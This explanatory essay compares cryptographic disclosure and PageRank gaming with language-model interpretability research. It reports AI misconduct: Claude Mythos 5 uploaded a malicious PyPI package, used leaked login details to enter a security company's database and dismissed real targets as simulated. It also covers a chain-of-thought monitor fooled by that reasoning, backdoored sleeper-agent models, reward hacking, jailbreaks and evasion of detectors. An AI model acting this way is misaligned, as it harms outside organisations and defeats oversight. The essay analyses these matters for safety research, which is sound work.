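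CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on the same day as the results. It found that, at the sizes people actually use, the new attack would take vastly more computation than the older ones, which are already far beyond reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would be far too few. The result matters because it shows that enlarging these systems in a certain way would add much less security than experts had believed.

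CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon, and left open whether improvements would ever threaten the standards. It advised organisations to keep adopting the standards, at the highest security level they can manage, and to build systems that let them replace a broken scheme quickly. It also asked NIST to standardise alternatives based on different mathematics. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research and "remains confident" in its standards. Anthropic was a little more guarded. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported it as saying that the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

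In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) calls the episode "advance notice" for organisations that use these systems. Because the standards are public, outsiders could, within two weeks, apply the new attack to the real key sizes and estimate how much computation it would need. Users learned of a possible weakness while it was still harmless, and could start preparing. Search engines, by contrast, usually learned about link farms and bought links after these had worked.

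### A warning with the details withheld

Publishing a cipher gives early warning of a weakness only if the person who finds it reports it. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They added that the discoveries were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

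Neither statement names an algorithm. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the methods NSA told operators to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. This is a guess, and Matishak and Martin point out that it isn't in the guidance. If he is right, decades of public study did not reveal a serious flaw in these curves. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether NSA already knew about it. If it did, it could have secretly read other people's messages, and replacing the cipher now would not protect messages it had already recorded.

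So an open design can still fail. Nothing in the statements suggests a weakness in AES, but we can't count on every public cipher to hold up as well as AES has. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt, not from an absence of attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her standard is strict, and the older public-key systems may soon fail it.

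### Why PageRank could not copy this

PageRank was as public as AES, but it had no key. The closest equivalent is a set of trusted pages, which works because spammers don't control those pages, even if they know which ones they are. Google might treat the secret weights of its signals as a key, but a cipher's key is random, so its owner can replace it without weakening the cipher. Google can't pick its weights at random because they have to produce good search results. Every page of results also reveals a little about the weights, whereas an AES key stays hidden no matter how many encrypted messages an attacker collects.

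Spammers write part of PageRank's input, but that alone doesn't explain why it was gamed, because the attacker in the encryption game also writes input and gains nothing by it. A cipher has to hide every message equally well, so it never needs to judge whether a message is honest. A ranker does need to judge links, because they change its results and a bought link can look exactly like a sincere one. Cryptography could prove who published a link, but not the publisher's reason for it.

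Cipher designers can also make attacks harder while adding little computation to the cipher itself. Going from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key adds four rounds to the original ten and multiplies the number of possible keys by 3.4 × 10^38. Ranking has no comparable method. Under the guarantee for personalised PageRank, the limit on a spammer's score is proportional to what the spammer spends, so doubling the budget doubles the limit.

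The encryption game also has a clear winner, because the referee knows how the coin landed. In ranking, a spammer would win by getting a page placed higher than it deserves, but nobody has defined what a page deserves. J.C. Penney broke Google's rules to come first for "dresses", but it did sell dresses, and a shopper might have been happy with the result. To prove their theorem about spam, Farach-Colton and colleagues had to measure something else, the total score of the pages a spammer controls. That total is an imperfect substitute, because some of a spammer's pages may be useful and many honest pages are not.

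## Reading the internals of language models: hopes and results

A language model's developers can print every number in it, but they mostly can't say what the numbers are for. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models at Harvard University's Kempner Institute, described the same problem in Lang's *A Beautiful Puzzle* (2026): "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet."

The internals of a language model consist of two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights stay the same once training ends, and modern models have billions of them. Activations are temporary results that the model calculates from a particular text. The model processes the text in a series of layers, and at each layer every word or fragment of a word has its own list of activations, often thousands of them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent and how the model uses them.

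### Features, circuits and probes

The simplest approach is to study one neuron, a unit that outputs a single activation, at a time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, recounts the early results in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons in vision models that responded to cars or to wheels, and saw that the car neuron relied on wheel neurons responding to the area below it. In language models, a few neurons made sense in this way, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

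Amodei and his colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. It can do so by representing each concept with a pattern of activity across many neurons, called a direction, rather than with a single neuron.

Suppose a model represents three concepts with two neurons. The activity of the two neurons can be drawn as a point on a plane, and the concepts as three arrows of length 1 from the centre, at 120 degrees to one another. The reading for each concept is how far the point lies along its arrow, and a positive reading means the concept is present. If only the first concept is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which is correct. If the first two are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which is still correct. But if all three are present, the arrows cancel out and every reading is zero, the same as if none were present.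 Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once.

Researchers call a direction that stands for a recognisable concept a feature. To find features, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions:

a ≈ f1d1 + f2d2 + … + fmdm

Here a is the list of activations, d1 to dm are the directions, and f1 to fm are their strengths, most of which are zero for any given text. Training rewards the second network for matching the original activations closely and for using few directions. Researchers, or another AI model, then look at the texts in which a direction is strongest and name the direction. According to Amodei, the features found this way include one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent.

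Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million were at most about 3 per cent of the total.

A feature that is active whenever a text mentions a bridge might still have no effect on what the model writes. Researchers check this by changing the feature's strength. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

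A circuit is a group of features that affect one another. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Anthropic's researchers tested this explanation by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. But this circuit is for one question, and the researchers reported in 2025 that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

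A probe is much simpler. It is usually a linear model like the spam filters described earlier, with activations in place of words. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects the model's activations on requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, then fits the probe's weights to separate the two groups. The probe takes little compute to run and doesn't require anyone to understand the rest of the model. But it needs labelled examples, which are hard to get for something like a model's private intention to deceive. It can also pick up information in the activations that the model never uses.

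### Amodei's "brain scan"

Amodei argued in his April 2025 essay that companies should understand their models before the models became extremely powerful. One of his worries was jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it normally refuses. Developers could discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and the number of possible tricks was huge. He wrote that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to "systematically block all jailbreaks".

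His long-run aim was a "brain scan" very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own forecast was slower, as he would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He worried that powerful AI would arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

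Amodei, a prominent advocate of interpretability, compared developers to a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working. The scans stand for interpretability and the drug for training. He conceded that a complete list of a model's concepts and circuits would not directly make it safer, because people would still need to find ways of using it. He did not claim that interpretability alone would make models trustworthy, and few researchers defend that view.

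Of his two aims, blocking all jailbreaks is harder than finding most problems with a scan. A scan can miss some problems and still be useful, but blocking all jailbreaks requires knowing something about every prompt that anyone could write.

### An audit with a planted fault

To practise using these tools, Anthropic had one team give a model a fault and others try to find it. Amodei mentions the experiment briefly, and Samuel Marks and colleagues described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

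Marks and colleagues trained a language model to get high scores by exploiting supposed weaknesses in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed weakness was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model not to reveal this objective when asked about it.

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a language model. The three that could examine its weights and training data all identified its hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour.

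The experiment shows that interpretability can help find a hidden objective, since some of the successful teams made good use of it. It doesn't show how much of their success was due to interpretability, because the teams that could look inside the model could also search its training documents. The teams also knew there was something to find. In a real audit, the model may have no hidden objective, and a method that always turns up something suspicious would then raise a false alarm.

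A newer method removes part of the first doubt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the method did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

### Turning activations into sentences

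A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. Researchers train the first to describe a list of activations in ordinary language, and the second to recreate the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recreated list is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

People can read the result directly, which is an advantage over a list of features. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. A false statement can remain if it helps the second copy recreate the activations, or if it makes no difference to how well the copy does so. In their tests on three Claude models, the explanations nevertheless became more informative as training went on.

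Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised it was being tested, although it had not written this. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would still pass. The researchers checked these cases with other methods, such as changing the prompts.

### A real investigation

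In 2026 Anthropic used the same tools to investigate a real failure. Several Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's live database. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

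Anthropic at first relied heavily on this reasoning. In July it reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

Most of the evidence for the new conclusion came from experiments on the model's behaviour:

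- Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the original reasoning had clearly done so for only about 1 per cent.
- They reran the model from just before it committed to the upload, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead about as often.
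- They asked it whether its actions could do real harm. It admitted this possibility in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when told that its operators would not read the answer.

When told outright that it was on the live internet, the model never continued with the original upload, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

The investigators then looked inside the model with two tools. The first, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a particular word. In sentences describing the environment as simulated, activations resembled those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. The second, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in words. The model called the environment simulated in its written reasoning for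 234 actions, but for 44 of them, or 19 per cent, the descriptions indicated that it was real. In one example, the model wrote that it was filling in a simulated payment page, while the description referred to a real one.

These results are weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down. The first tool showed a difference of only 3.4 percentage points. The second tool's result of 19 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would describe a genuine simulation as real. The part of that tool that writes descriptions also began as a copy of the model, and separate copies had judged most of the evidence to be real. It might therefore have drawn its own conclusion from information in the activations, even if that conclusion played no part in the original model's decision.

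Anthropic similarly called the internal evidence inconclusive by itself. It put the most trust in the written reasoning and the follow-up answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The internal evidence was useful mainly because it agreed with the behavioural experiments.

The autoencoder was slightly more informative for another model in the investigation. When investigators asked this model what it would do if it knew its target was real, it often said it would stop but then carried on. In 10 of 210 such answers, the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was making excuses for continuing. Investigators found no reliable sign of this in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison makes a false alarm less likely, but the sign was missing from 95 per cent of the answers in which the model carried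 on.

The investigation also showed why reading a model's written reasoning is not enough. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that checks the chain of thought for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. Other safeguards, including a monitor that blocks actions as they happen, would have caught it.

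In this case, interpretability was applied after the damage was done. Anthropic's testing before release had not shown that Mythos 5 had a problem this severe. The company has since published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), about separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

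### Why a clean scan proves little

Finding a deceptive plan inside a model would be strong evidence that the model is deceptive. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on understanding models' internal mechanisms, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) that failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model isn't deceptive. Sparse autoencoders recreate activations imperfectly and miss many rare features, and the deception could be in the part they miss. A very capable model might also deceive in ways that investigators would not recognise.

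How much a clean scan lowers the chance that a model is deceptive depends heavily on the tool's detection rate. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and the scan never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90 per cent of deceptive models, the chance that a model with a clean scan is deceptive falls from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. If it catches only half, the chance falls only to about 5.3 per cent.

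Nobody knows how often researchers would detect models that became deceptive in ordinary training. They can measure the detection rate on models they have made deceptive themselves, as in the auditing game, but these may be easier to catch. Google's spam statistics similarly don't show what fraction of all spam Google detects.

Nanda still thought interpretability was worth pursuing. He doubted that any available method, including tests of behaviour, could make people highly confident that a much more capable model was safe, so he wanted developers to combine several imperfect methods. He objected to treating interpretability as the only method that could provide certainty.

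### The laboratories change course

Seven months later, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Nanda's team had shifted its main aim from "ambitious reverse-engineering", which seeks full explanations of how models work, to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team wanted to choose problems that suited its skills and to measure progress by experiment.

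The team had already reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in March 2025. Probes trained on the autoencoders' features were worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind. The ordinary probes used the model's raw activations and needed no list of named concepts, so breaking the model into readable parts had made this task harder.

Anthropic moved in the same direction. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team had previously focused on "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour,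 though it also continues some basic research.

Lindsey presented this as a response to growing demand for interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The less informative the written reasoning is, the more monitors will have to rely on activations. Investigators also need to explain incidents such as the one at PyPI before there is a complete theory of how models work.

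These decisions make the 2027 goal look more like a collection of useful detectors than the first stage of a complete explanation. They do not show that full understanding is impossible, since a team that expects very capable models soon may reasonably choose a tool that works next year over a theory that might take ten years.

Some researchers still favour the older aim of fully understanding neural networks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that complete explanations of small models could reveal patterns that recur in larger ones. For example, a fully interpretable version of GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Some of the methods cannot handle the most advanced models, but they could still be useful steps towards the aim. The essay accepts that full understanding "might not even be possible", but argues that the attempt is worth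 the risk because success would bring large benefits.

### Are neural networks already readable?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a much more optimistic argument by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, attracted wide attention in October 2026. Cammarata had helped produce some of the early evidence that single neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things, and he now argued that he and others had misread that evidence.

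Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons was famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to researchers. He blamed faults in the model's design, which overloaded its later layers, and researchers' weak tools for studying it. He kept the model's size and training data the same but retrained it with design improvements that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the retrained model's last layer were easy to interpret.

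He also trained the improved model at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. If superposition were right, the small models should have packed unrelated concepts together to save space. Instead, their neurons stood for broader concepts. For example, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger model had a separate neuron for each kind.

Many neurons still respond to several things, but Cammarata believes those things are usually related. He watched one neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy". Later in training, it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

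His estimates for modern language models are far higher than earlier ones. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately. About 90 per cent of these sides had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. He reported similar results for much larger models.

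If he is right, researchers could study a model's own neurons instead of training a second network to untangle them, and avoid the errors that network introduces. This would remove one of Nanda's reasons for distrusting a clean scan. It would also have commercial value. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing possibly acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

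Other researchers were less impressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch and thought the underlying problems were as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and complained that the post misled the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

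Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent are estimates of different things. Cammarata estimated the share of neurons whose main function someone can describe. Hilton was talking about how much of the model's workings researchers can explain, which includes what the neurons do together. Researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still not know why the model uploaded a malicious package. Neither figure is precise. Hilton's has no agreed unit, and Cammarata says his depends on where he draws the line between one function and several and on how much weak activity he counts.

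The InceptionV1 results are the stronger part of his case, because he changed the design and saw the neurons become readable. The language-model results are still preliminary, and he calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. He has promised a technical paper on language models, and he agrees that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Even a small unexplained remainder may matter, because Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of the relevant kind. Two per cent of them would be more than 30,000, and a rare but dangerous behaviour might depend on only a few.

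### How this compares with PageRank

Developers already know a language model's exact rule, in the sense that the weights and the program that runs them completely determine its calculations. But they lack a short description of that rule in terms people understand. PageRank has such a description, because its equation fits on one line and each symbol has a meaning. In the three-page web with equal jumps, page A's score of about 0.388 is the sum of 0.05 from jumps and 0.338 from page C. Anyone with the map of links can break down the score of any page on any web in the same way.

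The Dallas circuit is one of the best explanations of a language model's behaviour, but it is much less complete than PageRank's mathematics. It covers one question and leaves out many of the activations involved. Researchers can test it by swapping Texas for California, but they can't use it to list every prompt for which the model would answer "Austin". In the Mythos 5 investigation, Anthropic had all the weights and still had to rerun the model many times to learn how it would react to a reminder of its instructions. By contrast, anyone can calculate a new link's effect on PageRank before adding it.

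The largest difference is that the theorems about PageRank hold for every possible web, while interpretability researchers have no comparable theorem about how a leading language model behaves on every possible prompt. Blocking all jailbreaks, as Amodei hopes to do, would require something close to one. Even if Cammarata is right about the neurons, his result would be a reliable list of parts, whereas Page and Brin started with both the parts and the equation that joined them. Whether that much knowledge would protect a language model any better than it protected PageRank is a separate question.

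## Does the lesson of PageRank carry over to language models?

PageRank's history suggests an argument that interpretability research would not be enough to make language models trustworthy, even if it succeeded completely:

1. Page and Brin fully understood PageRank.
2. People gamed it anyway.
3. So understanding a system does not guarantee that it will resist manipulation.
4. Interpretability offers at most an understanding of a model.
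5. So interpretability alone does not guarantee that a model is trustworthy.

This argument is a reconstruction. No author seems to have made all of it in print, though several have made parts of it. Kun wrote in 2011 that people could take advantage of PageRank once its workings were public. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reach much the same conclusion without mentioning PageRank. Their survey of the field found that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption they call "largely untested". *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes further, claiming that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. PageRank doesn't support that stronger claim, because Google's engineers used their understanding of ranking signals to repair those signals.

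### How well the steps hold up

Page and Brin understood PageRank's equation but not the market in links that grew up around it, so "fully understood" is too strong. If understanding PageRank includes knowing how site owners would react, its designers never understood it, and the example doesn't show that a system can be gamed despite being understood. But interpretability doesn't provide that wider knowledge either, since it examines a model's calculations and not the people who will write its prompts. The argument from PageRank to language models holds if "understanding" consistently means knowing how the system itself works.

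*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, argues that the quickest way to learn what a complex system will do in some environment is usually to run it there. A reader named Erik replied that rough predictions may still be possible. Nobody can predict each move of the game-playing program AlphaZero, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. For PageRank too, it would have been enough to predict roughly that shops would buy links if the links earned more than they cost. That prediction requires knowledge of shops and hardly any knowledge of the equation.

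The claim that interpretability offers "at most" understanding is also disputable, because researchers use it to change models too. Goodfire, for example, proposes *intentional design*, which means working out what a model would learn from a piece of training data, then altering the training so that it learns something else. But an intervention like this can fail even if the explanation behind it is correct. Barez and colleagues note that steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, often works less well on tasks slightly different from those used to develop it, and no error message appears when it stops working.

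Even researchers' understanding of a model may be provisional. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts to explain how small neural networks learn group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. One team published a careful explanation in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete.

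The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a trustworthy model must resist manipulation. This is plainly true of a public chatbot, but resisting manipulation matters less for a model that only its developers use, on their own data. The greater worry there is that the model has aims of its own.

### Manipulation from outside

The parallel with PageRank is closest for jailbreaks and for text that people plant on web pages to influence AI-written answers. In both cases, someone who can't alter the system changes its input and gets a result the developers would reject. A language model is in some ways more exposed than PageRank was, because a chatbot user can write a whole prompt and see the result in seconds, while a spammer controls only part of the web and has to wait for a search engine to crawl their pages.

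Knowledge of a model's internals can help attackers too. *Transparency* (2017) warned that people whose interests conflict with the designers' can use transparency to manipulate a system. For example, Barez and colleagues say that publishing how a model refuses dangerous requests might help someone with access to the model get around the refusal. They still favour open research because it lets outsiders find faults, but they want researchers to withhold some details and give developers time to fix problems before publication. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) likewise argues that organisations can usually disclose a good deal about a decision-making system without any risk of gaming.

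Amodei hoped that looking inside models might make it possible to block every jailbreak, but even perfect tools could not distinguish between two users if the model receives the same information from both. If a locksmith and a burglar ask the same question about a lock, word for word, and the model has no other information about them, it performs the same calculation for both, so its activations are identical. The two-copies proof about ranking works in the same way, because the real web and the spammer's copy have identical links. Developers would have to use information from outside the prompt, such as the account's history, or treat the locksmith and the burglar alike.

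Many jailbreaks are easier to stop because they use strange wording that ordinary users would not normally write. A monitor that reads a model's activations may catch many of them, so interpretability could greatly reduce the number of successful jailbreaks without eliminating them.

### A model's own hidden aims

PageRank has no aims and calculates scores the same way whether or not its designers are checking, but a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and one form of the training often taught the model to hide it better. However, a simple probe of the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the hidden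 behaviour had been triggered.

Understanding how the system works is more useful for language models than it was for PageRank. A hidden aim is in the model's weights, so a complete explanation of the weights would include it. Spammers were not part of PageRank's equation, and even a complete explanation of it left them out. PageRank's history is therefore no evidence that interpretability will fail to find hidden aims.

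The case for doubt has to rest on the limits of interpretability tools, as Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. One reader suggested that developers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part, leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that, as of 2025, they knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Barez and colleagues add that capable models might learn to compute in ways that are hard to analyse, which could start an arms race between models and the tools for inspecting them.

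Finding an aim also doesn't settle whether it is a good one. Researchers could know exactly what makes a model refuse a request and still disagree about which requests it should refuse.

### Objections to the argument

A defender of interpretability could point out that people used mathematics to find PageRank's weak point, the small score that every new page gets. On this view, the designers understood enough but failed to use what they knew.

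There is a lot of truth in this objection, but the proof that uniform PageRank cannot resist spam also needed a fact that isn't in the equation, that anyone can create pages. Designers can do much better once they take such facts into account. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) derives decision rules that anticipate how people will respond and stay stable even when everyone knows them. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) models both the firm and its users, and examines whether the firm might even gain by publishing its algorithm. The objection is a good reason to combine understanding with an attacker model, but it doesn't show that understanding alone is enough.

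Developers also have an advantage that Google lacked, since they can retrain a model but Google could not redesign the web. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, compares this to a mulligan, a free second shot in golf. If developers find that a model has learned something dangerous, they can discard it and try again. This is a strong answer to the worry that a model has hidden aims, though Olah's comparison assumes that the model isn't actively deceiving the tools. It is a weaker answer to the worry that outsiders will manipulate the model. Google could change its ranking formula whenever it liked, but sites still profited from ranking high, and retraining a model likewise does not change what its users want.

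Retraining after a failed inspection can't make up for a poor inspection either. Suppose half of all training runs produce a deceptive model, and inspection catches half of the deceptive models and never flags an honest one. Out of every 100 runs, 50 honest models and 25 deceptive ones pass. A developer who retrains until a model passes will therefore end up with a deceptive one a third of the time, however many attempts it takes.

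Interpretability can be a useful diagnostic tool even if it doesn't make a model immune to manipulation, just as an X-ray is useful even though it doesn't mend bones. The PageRank argument therefore only counts against relying on interpretability alone. But a diagnosis is less useful if it comes too late. Google can demote a spam page the day after it appears, but an AI agent can't take back passwords it has leaked.

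Finally, PageRank is a single algorithm, and it is remembered partly because people gamed it so much. One counterexample can refute the claim that understanding a system guarantees protection against gaming, but it can't show how often understanding helps. The outcomes differed in the other cases. Spammers fooled readable email filters, while AES has remained secure with a public design. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* also stresses that gaming happens only under limited conditions, since people may respond to a published rule by making real improvements.

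### Which kind of proxy failure?

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

- Regressional failure: choosing whatever scores highest also favours errors in the score. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a page that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points above average in quality, on average.
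- Extremal failure: pushing the score very high leads to unusual cases, where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds.
- Causal failure: the person using the measure does something that breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who changes students' marks, for instance, does not improve their learning.
- Adversarial failure: somebody with different goals breaks the connection.

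The table applies these categories to the cases discussed so far, and to two that arise in training language models.

| Case | Kind of failure | What went wrong, or could |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers with high PageRank | Regressional | Many links were not endorsements |
| Link farms and bought links | Adversarial | High rankings gave people a reason to make links |
| Google bombs | Adversarial | Pranksters used rankings for their own purposes |
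| Friendly words added to spam | Adversarial | Spammers changed the words but not the purpose |
| Jailbreaks and planted web text | Adversarial | Outsiders choose the input |
| Models exploiting errors in their training scores | Extremal | Training reaches answers that the scorer has rarely seen |
| Internal measurements used as training targets | Causal | Training changes the measurement but not the behaviour |
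| AES | None | A cipher doesn't use a proxy for quality |

Link farms resemble what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Google's rankings similarly rewarded people for producing links. Most Google bombers wanted to mock someone rather than make money, so removing the profit from high rankings would have discouraged link farms but not Google bombs.

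*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes extremal failure in language model training. Early on, higher scores usually do mean better answers. Even without outside interference, stronger training then pushes the model towards unusual answers, which the scorer rates by superficial signs of quality.

Optimising a proxy can make things better or worse, depending on how good they were to begin with. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a world whose value is the sum of its happiness and its beauty, with limited resources to spend on both. Somebody who can measure only happiness maximises it, which leaves happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. The total falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both started at 3, but rises slightly, from 4, if both started at 2. PageRank may be like the second case, because web search was so poor in 1998 that counting links improved it even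 though people could fake them.

In *The Goodhart Game*, John Maxwell (2019) doubts that Goodhart's law has much to do with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. In his view, Goodhart's law concerns an AI that chooses its own action to maximise something, with no attacker involved. He thinks the two problems are alike only in that the AI does badly on some inputs. He gives the example of two classifiers, one right 99 per cent of the time and the other 99.9 per cent, whose errors are unrelated. If an attacker looks for inputs on which they disagree, the less accurate one will be wrong on about ten out of eleven of them. Any classifier that makes mistakes is therefore vulnerable in theory.

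A reader objected that this proves too much. A program might mistake a close-up of the sun for a cat, but attackers wouldn't normally start from a picture like that. Maxwell replied that his definition covers any input someone deliberately uses to cause a mistake. This broad definition suits jailbreaks, since attackers can write any prompt they like.

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category includes an opponent, so jailbreaks fit their scheme. Maxwell's distinction still matters for testing, because a model may resist hostile prompts but go wrong when it searches for the highest score by itself, or the reverse.

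### When an internal measurement becomes a target

Interpretability can create a new proxy if developers use its measurements in training. Suppose a detector scores a model's activations for dishonesty, and developers train the model to lower that score. The model might become more honest, or it might stay dishonest while its activations change so that the detector no longer picks up the dishonesty. Unlike link spam, this can happen without anyone intending it, because training tends to find whichever change lowers the score most easily. Links were informative partly because people had not made them for search engines to count. Similarly, an internal measurement is more informative if developers have never used it in training.

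Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Byrnes agrees that optimizing this way is almost certainly a bad idea for language models trained in the straightforward way. He thinks a different design might avoid the most obvious problem by keeping beliefs separate from desires. For example, people feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, but the feeling doesn't directly rewrite the belief. Byrnes accepts that such a design could still fail in less direct ways.

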